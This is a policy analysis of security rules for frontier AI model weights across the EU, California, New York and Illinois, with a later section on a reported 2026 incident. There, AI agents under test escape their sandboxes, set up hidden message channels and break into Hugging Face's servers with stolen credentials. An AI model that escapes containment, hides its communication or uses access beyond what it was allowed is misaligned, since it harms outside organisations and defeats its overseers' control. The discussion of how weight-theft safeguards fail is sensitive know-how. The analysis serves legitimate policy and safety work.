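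Companies' published frameworks are self-reports. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they recorded a score, supporting quotations and their reasons.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best in the group on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, which suggests that developers could improve by adopting practices already in use. The median for risk treatment was 21 per cent, but this category includes safeguards against misuse and evidence that a model is safe, as well as protection against model theft, so the score does not measure security alone.

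The graders assessed written commitments, which they acknowledge may not reflect what companies do. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and the scoring involved judgement. A company with excellent defences could score badly because it kept them secret, sometimes for good reason, since details can help attackers. Another could write an impressive framework and neglect its servers. The low scores therefore show that the public usually can't tell from a framework what a company will do, which is a serious weakness in a law that relies on frameworks, as California's does. They don't show that most laboratories are insecure.

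### Whether to demand protection against states

The case for defending against states rests on what they could gain and what they have already done. A state that stole a model able to automate AI research could catch up with years of a rival's work. RAND notes that US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft have all suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. The US Department of Defense alone budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of were never made public, so publicly known cases understate the threat.

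One objection is that such protection would slow research. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a company can secure its weights only if it cuts access to a few dozen people or fewer. Others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. The SL5 draft would also require staff to test and digitally sign all code before it runs near the weights. Large transfers between sites would have to travel on encrypted disks, which the drafters concede may make it infeasible to train one model across several locations. One speculative workaround is to carry disks of training updates between the sites once a day.

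RAND replies that well-designed software can let researchers work with a model without being able to copy its weights, which reduces the conflict over access. The task force proposes that a laboratory build the facilities early but turn on the full restrictions only when a model warrants them, within six months of deciding to do so. Its researchers could work normally until then. The laboratory would still have to pay for special buildings and hardware that it might never need, while a rival that skipped this expense could spend the money on training.

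Critics also doubt that companies can secure their systems alone. A private employer can check references and interview applicants but cannot run a government security clearance. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting as the closest private substitute and leave open whether this would be enough. Both RAND and Belfield expect companies to need help from security agencies to reach the highest security levels. Developers also depend on their chip suppliers. According to the SL5 draft, the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips relies on the computer's main processor, and commercial chips are not designed to withstand physical attack. New hardware features take years to develop.

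Governments could provide some of this help. Mitch and colleagues at RAND describe an arrangement in which companies regulate themselves while the government shares intelligence, lends technical expertise and helps to write standards. The SL5 drafters suggest classified contracts or new legal powers for vetting. A company has to trust its own government to rely on such help. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating domestically, and closer ties with those services would do little to solve that problem.

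A defence can be useful without being perfect. RAND requires only that an SL5 system could plausibly stop most of a capable state's top-priority operations. Even a delay has value, since a model stolen a year later may no longer be among the best. Stronger security may also force a state to reserve its rarest methods for a few targets. The most pessimistic experts think no defence would seriously hinder a top-priority operation, and if they are right, spending on SL5 would be wasted. The benefits of stronger security are hard to measure, because successful thefts may stay secret and nobody can count the attacks a state decided not to attempt.

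Developers could not meet SL5 on their own today because of the difficulties with staff and chips, which is a strong reason not to require it for every frontier model now. Waiting until a model clearly needs SL5 would also fail, since the buildings and hardware would be ready years too late. A better rule would make developers prepare now and require SL5 once a model reached a specified ability. The EU's Code offers some basis for this because developers must take the expected abilities of their models into account when setting their security goal. California could enforce such a plan only if the developer had included it in its own framework.

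## The safeguards required for model weights and the systems around them

Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure but does not specify any safeguards. Appendix 4 of the EU's Code of Practice contains the most detailed list in the frontier AI rules. California, New York and Illinois leave the choice of safeguards to large developers.

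Each entry in Appendix 4 pairs an objective, such as preventing unauthorised access to stored weights, with a measure for achieving it, such as encryption. Under Measure 6.2 of the European Commission's text, a developer may substitute a different measure if it achieves the same objective, and may phase the safeguards in as a model becomes more capable. The list also matters to companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, because Commission guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen suggest these companies carry out a "gap analysis" comparing their own measures with the Code's.

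An outsider who wants the weights has to get into the company's network, reach a machine that can read them and move a very large file out before anyone stops the transfer, while an insider can skip the first step.

### Getting into the network

Identity and access control makes people and programs prove who they are and limits what each can reach. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* lists strong passwords, restrictions on sharing accounts, and multi-factor authentication, which makes a stolen password useless without a second proof such as a physical key. It also lists "zero trust" architecture, in which systems check every request instead of trusting anyone already on the office network. This stops an intruder who takes over one laptop from moving freely to the servers that hold the weights.

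These measures stop most attacks that rely on guessed or stolen passwords. They fail if the attacker takes over a session after an employee has logged in, because the attacker is using a valid login. An attacker can also trick an employee into approving a login, or exploit a flaw in software that the company has not updated. The Code therefore adds email filters, rules on USB sticks and other removable media, and regular software updates. Updates can't fix a flaw that the software's maker has not discovered, and intelligence agencies collect such flaws.

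### Reaching the weights

A developer usually keeps several copies of a model, for example as backups or to serve customers from different data centres, and a thief needs only one. The Code calls for a secure registry of every device and location that stores the weights, and for alerts when someone copies them to a device the company doesn't manage. The registry helps the security team protect every known copy, but it fails if an engineer makes a copy for a quick test and nobody records it.

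The next safeguard limits how people and programs can use the copies. A hardened interface lets a researcher send the model questions and read its answers, but not open the file that contains the weights. The developer must explicitly authorise each person and program with access, review those permissions at least every six months and have the interface software checked for leaks. Six months is a long interval, since an engineer who changes jobs in January could keep access until June unless the company removes it sooner.

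Researchers may have to bypass the hardened interface to change the weights or study the model's internal calculations, so the Code limits how many people can do this but doesn't set a number. It also requires developers to give model evaluators, where appropriate, access to internal data and to the model version with the fewest safety restrictions. Developers must take into account the security risk this access creates and add suitable protection, and outside evaluators must have their own information security procedures.

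Encryption scrambles the stored file so that only someone with the key can read it. The Code specifies at least 256-bit security, so an attacker trying every key would face about 10⁷⁷ possibilities, far more than any computer could test. The keys belong on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that keeps them apart from the computer's ordinary storage. Encryption protects the weights if a thief steals a disk or intercepts a transfer, but not if the thief controls a computer that is allowed to use the key, because that computer will decrypt the file.

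A computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model. The Code permits this only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, and it calls for confidential computing "as appropriate". In confidential computing, the processor sets aside a protected area of memory that even the machine's administrator can't read. The hardware produces a signed record of the software loaded there, which is called attestation. A separate server compares the record with the approved software and releases the decryption key only if they match.

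An administrator who loads altered software to copy the weights never receives the key, because only approved software can obtain it. This method fails if the approved software itself has a flaw that leaks data, and it is weaker against someone who can physically tamper with the computer.

### Moving the weights out

Limiting outgoing data slows the theft of model weights because the files are so large. The weights of a model with 400 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 800 gigabytes. A thief could copy them in about 11 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. Capping outgoing traffic from those servers at one megabyte a second would stretch the theft to more than nine days, giving the security team time to notice. The Code mentions output limits as one way to harden an interface, and Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to restrict outgoing traffic for this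 purpose.

The cap can't be lower than the traffic customers need. A model that writes a million tokens a second for its users, at about four bytes each, sends about four megabytes a second in answers alone. An attacker who could hide the weights in 1 per cent of that traffic would need about 230 days to extract the whole file. Storing each weight less precisely, in half a byte, would cut this to about 58 days, though the stolen model might perform somewhat worse.

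A limit on outbound traffic works best when the company also monitors that traffic for unusual patterns. The limit does not stop someone from physically removing a disk.

### Attacks through suppliers and staff

Attackers can also tamper with something the developer gets from a supplier, such as a software library, a chip or training data. One common check uses a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file on its way from the supplier, its hash will no longer match the one the supplier published. But a matching hash shows only that the file is the one the supplier released. In 2024 a programmer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. A trusted volunteer had built it into the official release, so the tampered version would have passed a hash check.

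Appendix 4 covers only part of this problem. It requires developers to review the security of any software interface that can access the weights and to check training data for signs of tampering, but it imposes no general duty to vet suppliers. A developer could follow every listed measure and still install compromised network equipment.

Staff vetting is meant to keep untrustworthy people away from the weights. Under the Code, developers check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, who might reasonably gain that access, or who could reach the systems that control it. These checks can uncover a false CV or a criminal record, but they cannot predict how someone with a clean record will respond to a later bribe or threat. The Code also requires training in recognising and reporting insider threats.

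Two-person approval means nobody can copy the weights alone. Suppose 200 employees can each copy them without approval, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to steal them in a given year. The chance that at least one is willing is about 18 per cent. Cutting the group to 20 people reduces it to 2 per cent. Keeping all 200 but requiring a second person's approval has a similar effect, because the chance that at least two are willing is just under 2 per cent, and those two would still have to find each other.

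Two-person approval gives no protection if the second person approves requests without reading them, or if one administrator can rewrite the approval software. Anthropic said in 2025 that it required two-party authorisation for access to its weights. Appendix 4 does not list two-person approval, but a developer could use it as part of its protection against insider threats.

### Detecting theft and testing the defences

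Good logs record who opened or copied a file, when, and from which machine. They help a security team stop a theft in progress or work out afterwards what the thief took. The Code requires software that detects suspicious activity on all networks and devices, and a security team to monitor the alerts and respond. An intruder with administrator rights may try to erase the evidence, so companies often send logs to a separate system where nobody can alter earlier entries.

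Logs are less useful against someone whose access looks normal and whose actions resemble ordinary office work. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing the company's AI trade secrets. According to the indictment, he pasted material into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account.

Physical security keeps unauthorised people out of data centres and other sensitive areas. The Code also requires regular inspections for unauthorised people and devices, such as a small recorder attached to a server. Entry records don't prove that a badge's owner was present. In the Ding case, prosecutors said that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a US office while he was in China. If a cloud company owns the building, the developer also depends on that company's guards and on having the right to inspect.

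In penetration testing, hired experts attack a company's systems to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. A clean result applies only to the systems the testers were allowed to attack, as they were at the time of the test. The Code calls for frequent penetration tests, rewards for outsiders who find flaws in public-facing systems, and periodic tests of staff integrity. It requires independent outside reviews only if the developer's own expertise is inadequate, and a developer has an interest in judging its own team to be good enough.

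### The clause in three state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer's framework to describe its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". New York and Illinois have copied the clause almost word for word. None of the three laws mentions encryption, logging or any other specific safeguard.

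The surrounding text differs slightly between the two states. A California framework describes how the developer "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. A sentence promising to restrict access might be enough in California but not detailed enough in New York. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules under the law. It could turn the general clause into specific requirements without new legislation.

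The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, but it doesn't require the framework that contains the security clause until a year later, and even then the developer chooses its own practices. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* instead gives 1 January 2027 as the date from which Illinois requires developers to adopt safeguards for their weights.

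The state clause is also narrower than the EU's. If an intruder logs in with a stolen password and runs an unreleased model on the developer's own servers, it is doubtful whether the state clause applies, because the intruder has neither modified nor transferred the weights. The EU's Code covers unauthorised access as well as theft. Its definition of exfiltration also includes a model's "associated assets", although the detailed measures in Appendix 4 mostly protect the weights and barely cover training methods.

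### Standards and their legal force

All three state laws require the framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards. This gives otherwise voluntary standards some legal effect. A developer that states in its framework that it follows a particular standard can face a penalty if it does not, even though it could lawfully have left the standard out.

One candidate is ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. A company assesses its risks, chooses controls to deal with them and can hire an accredited certifier to check the system. The company decides which parts of the business the certificate covers, so it may cover the customer website but not the computers that hold the model weights.

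NIST has been adapting its general guidance to AI. Its Cyber AI Profile, published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies its existing Cybersecurity Framework to the protection of AI systems and to attacks and defences that use AI. A separate set of overlays selects security controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue for particular situations, and NIST planned one for AI developers.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) covers AI systems in general and addresses risks such as data poisoning. Its duties include training staff, protecting and monitoring AI assets, testing rigorously and disposing of data securely, according to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI policies (*UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, 2025). The government intended the code to become the basis of a global standard at ETSI, a European standards body, which has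 since published EN 304 223. The code and the standard set a baseline for many kinds of organisation, and neither specifically addresses the theft of frontier models by a foreign state.

China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, mainly covers the legality of training data and the content of a model's answers. It therefore overlaps only slightly with Western rules on weight security, and a developer that met it would still have to do most of the work in Appendix 4.

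| Text | What it asks for | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) | Adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure | Binding |
| EU Code of Practice | Appendix 4 safeguards, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the Act |
| California, SB 53 | Describe, publish and follow own practices | Binding |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, described in detail | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
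| Illinois, SB 315 | The same as California, with a yearly outside audit | Framework and audit binding from 1 January 2028 |
| UK code and ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline security for AI systems | Voluntary |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile and SP 800-53 overlays | Security outcomes and selected controls for AI | Voluntary for private companies |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | A system for choosing, running and reviewing controls | Voluntary unless a contract or law requires it |
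| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | Security of training data, models and services | Recommended standard that supports official assessments |

The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

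### Who may copy the weights?

These texts differ widely in what they require when an engineer copies a new model's weights from the training site to a second data centre that will serve customers. The company needs to know who may make the copy and what record to keep.

| Text | Who may copy the weights | What record the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | People and software with explicit authorisation, reviewed at least every six months | A registry of every device and location that stores the weights, plus alerts for copies to unmanaged devices |
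| California, SB 53 | Anyone the developer's own framework allows | Whatever the framework promises |
| New York, RAISE Act | Anyone the framework allows, with the practice described in detail | Whatever the framework promises, described in detail |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Anyone the framework allows | Whatever the framework promises, plus an outside auditor's report |
| NIST SP 800-53 | People who need the access for their work; one optional control requires two people to approve | What happened, when, where, from what source, with what result and who was involved |

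Under the EU's Code, an engineer copying model weights to a second data centre must have authorisation and log in with more than a password. The company must encrypt the weights in transit and add the second data centre to its registry of storage locations. The listed measures don't require a colleague to approve the copy, and they don't set a minimum period for keeping the access log.

In California, whether an engineer may copy model weights alone depends on what the company has published. If its framework promises that two people will approve every copy, the company may be fined when an engineer breaks that rule, even though the same copy could satisfy the EU's Code. If the framework says only that the company "restricts access to authorised staff", the state has little to enforce. New York officials could object that this wording lacks the required detail, and an Illinois auditor could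 ask for the records behind it.

SP 800-53 gives the most detail on what logs should contain, but it lets each organisation decide which events to record and how long to keep the records. One developer could delete its logs after 30 days and another after three years, and both could claim to follow the same control. If a theft were discovered after six months, only the second developer would still have the logs needed to trace it.

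A company could satisfy all five with one procedure. It would authorise the engineer by name, require a colleague's approval, encrypt the file, update the registry and record the transfer in a log that neither employee could alter. It would then describe the procedure in its framework, perhaps without the exact commands and locations.

### Evidence that several regulators could use

The European AI Office could use the list of authorised staff, the six-monthly reviews, the registry and the transfer logs to check compliance with the Code's measures. California's Attorney General could use the same records to check whether the developer had followed its framework, and an Illinois auditor or an ISO 27001 certifier could also examine them.

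Other evidence is harder to reuse. American law has no equivalent of the EU's Security Goal, so a California framework may list excellent safeguards without specifying which attackers they are meant to stop. Evidence prepared for the EU may also leave a gap in California, where the state clause covers unauthorised changes to the weights. A developer could compare hashes over time to show that nobody had altered the file, but Appendix 4 doesn't specifically require this.

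Outside reviews may not transfer between jurisdictions either. Illinois bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent audit requirement. The EU's Code calls for independent security reviewers in some cases, but its Appendix 4 doesn't set out the same financial test. A review by a consultancy that owned shares in the developer might therefore satisfy the Code but not Illinois law. An Illinois audit may also fall short of a technical security review, because it examines whether the company complied with the law and with its own framework, which may commit the company to very little.

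The texts also differ in how they treat confidential details. In California, a developer's framework is public, but the developer may remove material to protect its cybersecurity or trade secrets. It must describe the kind of material removed, give its reasons, and keep the full version for five years. The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions unless national security law requires them. Illinois gives auditors access to the unredacted material, but the developer may require them to read it on its premises and take no copies.

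A developer could deal with this by keeping one full internal record and preparing different versions of it. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers document which safeguards they considered and why they chose the ones they did. It allows developers to leave security weaknesses out of public documents, especially if auditors can see the details. METR (2025) has published a template framework that draws mainly on the EU's Code and partly on SB 53. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with either, so a company would still have to check each duty separately.

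### Fixed lists or required outcomes

A prescriptive rule lists the safeguards a company must have, such as encrypting stored weights with at least 256-bit security. An outcome rule states the result the safeguards must achieve, such as preventing criminals from obtaining the weights.

Lists are easier to audit because two inspectors who examine the same server should agree on whether the company has encrypted the file. Two governments can also compare their lists line by line. Companies often want this certainty. The UK government's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* reports that 80 per cent of respondents supported the government's plan for a code and a global standard, but respondents repeatedly asked for more detail on how to implement the code. Industry groups supply some of that detail. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model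 Providers (MP)* (2026) explains how model developers can apply controls in 18 areas of security.

Attackers can also read a list of safeguards, and they will look for a route it doesn't cover, such as a supplier or an unrecorded copy of the weights. Lists also go out of date. Appendix 4 names the Trusted Platform Module and 802.1x, a way of checking devices that join a network, but better technology may replace both.

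An outcome rule, which requires a company to prevent the theft of model weights without listing the safeguards it must use, stays valid when attackers change their methods. If criminals learn to defeat a safeguard, the company has to replace it. But a regulator can rarely observe the outcome, since a successful theft may stay secret. Outcome rules are also hard to harmonise because regulators in two countries could disagree about whether the same evidence is good enough.

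The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved some way from measurable targets. It contained no key performance indicators, stated that none were expected in the final version, and strengthened the reporting commitments instead. The final Code fixes the objectives but lets developers replace the listed measures. A company can therefore adopt better technology without waiting for a new Code, and the AI Office can still compare that technology with the listed measures.

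This compromise has drawbacks. A cautious company may keep an outdated measure because following the list is less work than defending an alternative. The AI Office needs enough technical skill to recognise a poor substitute. The Code also adds "as appropriate" to some of its most demanding measures, including confidential computing, frequent penetration tests and outside reviews, which gives developers the most room to argue about measures that are likely to be expensive.

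The Code's structure is still the better model for harmonisation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested when the Code came out that its safety and security chapter might shape expectations worldwide. Governments could agree on the objectives and let each regulator publish a list of measures it accepts as meeting them. Multi-factor authentication, encryption and a registry of copies belong on every list because they are well understood and quick to inspect. New York could adopt such a list through its Department of Financial Services. Experts disagree about which measures work against foreign intelligence services, so a fixed list of those defences would give false confidence. Regulators would learn more about them from attack tests by skilled outsiders.

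## Keeping AI agents contained during testing and internal use

Most of the safeguards in Appendix 4 keep intruders away from a model. In 2026, after AI agents under test broke into other organisations' computers, developers also had to protect outsiders from their own models. An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it run code or fetch web pages over many steps without a person directing each one. Before releasing a model, developers test how dangerous it could be by giving it hacking tasks to carry out as an agent. A criminal who wants to misuse a model must first steal it or get past its refusals, but an agent under test already runs on the developer's computers, often with its refusals switched off.

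The organisations an AI agent might attack during a test have no contract with the developer and no say in how the test is run. A developer at least loses business if someone steals its model weights, so it has even less commercial reason to pay to protect these organisations than to protect itself.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, including a research model it did not intend to release. The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to exploit a weakness in software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without direct internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had left off the safeguards it applies to customers' models to see what the models could do.

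OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may have no solution. The agents rarely gave up, and many looked for the answers elsewhere. They could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and had access to the internet. Agents exploited flaws in this service, some of them previously unknown, to get online, where they left messages for one another. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93 per cent were among the 198 unsolved ones.

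The agents then searched for answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the public internet and used them together with flaws in the company's software. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Many of the agents already had the answer they needed but believed the scoring program would reject it. OpenAI's version of the program did not include the check they were trying to pass, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

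*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' conduct for the research groups METR and Redwood Research over six days at OpenAI's offices. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used the unauthorised message channel. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Public knowledge of the earlier warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

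| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message channel and others reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
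| 5 July | Staff found that someone had taken administrator control of the package service | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 to 13 July | Agents got back online and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
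| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began to stop the ExploitGym runs and investigate |
| 20 and 21 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the break-in | It told Hugging Face on the 20th and the public on the 21st |

OpenAI made the connection almost by accident, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Willison (2026) reports this in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, drawing on the company's conference talk.

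### Which safeguards were missing

All the sandboxes relied on the package service, which made it a weak point. OpenAI had also given many agents the same credential for it, so they could build their first message channel without exploiting any flaw. Agents that were supposed to work alone could then share what they found.

OpenAI already had software that checks a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, for signs of misconduct, but had not switched it on for the ExploitGym runs. The company says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, since OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying what these agents had done.

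OpenAI could justify testing the model without refusals, since testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. It later found that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers use. Testing that way would have been safer but would have measured something else. Monitoring that only observes the model avoids this problem because it doesn't have to change what the model can do.

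Poor decisions contributed as much to the breach as missing technology. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. The clearest came on 27 June, when staff knew that agents were using the package service as a message board and a route into other parts of the network, but let the test continue. Staff had two weeks to stop the agents before the break-in at Hugging Face.

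By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models, but it found and closed one more version on 29 July. It later paused some training of its newest models. Staff who receive a severe alert must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that frontier training should take place without live internet access and that developers should not rely on sandboxes alone.

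### Other cases in 2026

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. It found three in which its Claude models had reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to The Space Lab's *Trump’s White House Is Testing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google* (2026). Anthropic found these incidents only through this retrospective review. Such failures are rare, but a developer that runs tests on this scale can expect some to happen.

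On 23 September, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that one of OpenAI's agents had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health scheme. Thinkable Review's *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations* reports some doubt about whether the agent hacked the portal or merely read published information. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that OpenAI's models also reached Canadian government systems.

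### What the proposals would require

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, attributes the breaches to neglect of well-known precautions. In *EFF to Lawmakers*, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) argue that long-standing practices such as stronger sandboxing and monitoring could have prevented the Hugging Face incident or reduced its harm. They want new laws to close gaps in existing ones, so that companies cannot take unreasonable risks with the public's security. Their proposals cover developers and deployers that run tests or tasks highly likely to cause harm. The compute thresholds in current laws can miss some of these, because a dangerous test can involve a fairly small model.

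In November, *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) repeated the argument and added that developers had monitored their tests poorly and so discovered most of the incidents long after they occurred.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a blueprint for lawmakers dated 21 October 2026, spreads responsibility more widely. It asks governments to require developers, inference providers (services that host and run models), deployers (organisations that offer models or AI applications to the public) and users to secure the systems they each control. OpenAI also wants lessons from recent incidents to strengthen alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend).

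Three US agencies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, published more detailed advice on 16 October. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* ("SI" stands for super intelligence) describes ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. The practices address what the agencies call control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits.

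EFF and the agencies both favour stronger sandboxing. The agencies recommend an allowlist, which blocks every network destination the operator has not approved, and a monitored gateway for the remaining traffic. An allowlist alone would not have prevented the July incident, because the agents needed the package service and OpenAI would have approved it. The operator must also ensure that an approved service cannot forward requests to the internet. OpenAI now blocks internet access around the whole cluster of computers as well as around each sandbox. It says its security work since July has caused significant cost and delay to its research.

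**Credentials.** The agencies advise giving agents access only to what their task requires, so hundreds of them should not share one login. OpenAI withdrew the shared credential on 5 and 6 July, but two days later the agents found another way in, so OpenAI needed other safeguards too. The blueprint's duty on users might apply to the Hugging Face customers who had left their credentials exposed. Their carelessness did not let the agents out of OpenAI's network, however, and a law that treated their failure and OpenAI's alike would reduce the pressure on the developer.

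EFF and OpenAI both want more monitoring. The agencies go into greater detail. They advise operators to plant decoys that reveal when an agent has strayed, test the monitors with simulated attacks, and plan for shutting agents down if a monitor fails. They also advise operators to start or resume a test only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

**Notice to affected parties.** The agencies ask companies to meet their legal reporting duties, share details of incidents and near misses with the government, and, where appropriate, inform the public as early as they can. OpenAI's revised response plan specifies who decides whether to notify affected parties. In July, Hugging Face needed OpenAI to find the link sooner. A duty to warn victims promptly, whatever the deadline, would have made little difference, because OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the link.

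A developer may hire a testing firm that runs the model on a cloud company's servers. Under the blueprint's principle, the cloud company would secure the servers and the testing firm would secure its own equipment. This is fair, since neither can fix what it does not control. But if a badly configured test let an agent out, each party could blame another. The developer should therefore remain responsible for the test as a whole, because it knows most about the model and can withdraw access to it. It could assign specific duties to the others by contract.

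### What existing law covers

EU law goes furthest in regulating internal testing. Article 55(1)(b) of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. The Code of Practice lists loss of control among those risks. The Code's security goal must cover insider threats, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems, so developers that follow the Code already need some way to confine their models. Because this security duty was written to address stolen weights, the duty on systemic risk is a better fit for an agent that attacks another company without copying out its own weights, provided that the possible harm is large enough to count as systemic.

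The Act's exclusion for models used only in research may also apply to the model behind most of the July activity. The Act would cover GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model involved, if the company offered it in Europe. In either case, the Commission could not have fined OpenAI in July, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August.

California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force. Its cybersecurity clause covers only the developer's own unreleased weights, not an agent that breaks into someone else's servers. Another clause requires a large developer's framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. But the law defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's accounts of the Hugging Face break-in describe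 nothing on that scale. California could still act if a developer had broken a promise to contain its tests.

| Text | In force in July 2026 | How it reaches internal testing | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, but the Commission could not yet enforce it | Systemic risks from development, and models that try to copy themselves out | Models kept purely for research may fall outside the Act |
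| California, SB 53 | Yes | Catastrophic risk from internal use | Smaller break-ins, unless the developer's own framework covers them |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, starts 1 January 2027 | Largely follows California | Largely the same as California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No, frameworks due from 1 January 2028 | Largely follows California, with a yearly audit | Largely the same as California |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | No, published in October 2026 | Isolation, monitoring, shutdown and recovery | Voluntary |

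OpenAI's proposals for a federal law had the same gap. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published in June, proposed security for unreleased weights but reporting only of critical incidents "involving deployed models". A month later, a model that OpenAI had never deployed was the main cause of the incident. The paper also proposed regular outside assessments of companies' internal monitoring, which might have revealed that the ExploitGym runs had no chain-of-thought monitoring.

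General hacking law applies to everyone, but it fits these cases awkwardly. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI instructed the agents to enter Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Thinkable Review favours liability over new regulators and proposes amending hacking laws where they fall short. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, is reportedly investigating OpenAI over the incident, according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*.

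### Whether ordinary security rules are enough

EFF's argument fits most of the July timeline. A company doesn't need a theory of AI to know that it should give each program its own credential, or keep a test offline after finding an unknown administrator in its systems. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, accepts part of this argument in *The Defender's Window*, where he admits that the company underestimated its models' real-world hacking abilities and lists "doing the basics correctly" among its priorities. Ordinary security rules are also easier to align between countries because they already have standards and trained auditors.

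Supporters of AI-specific rules reply that the agents were not ordinary software. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security had. OpenAI found that attempts to probe its systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had reinforced this behaviour. A normal security audit would not have found this, because it looks at servers and passwords. The agents also influenced one another. One recognised that it should not harm real infrastructure, but went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to go. Others saw the same message board and refused.

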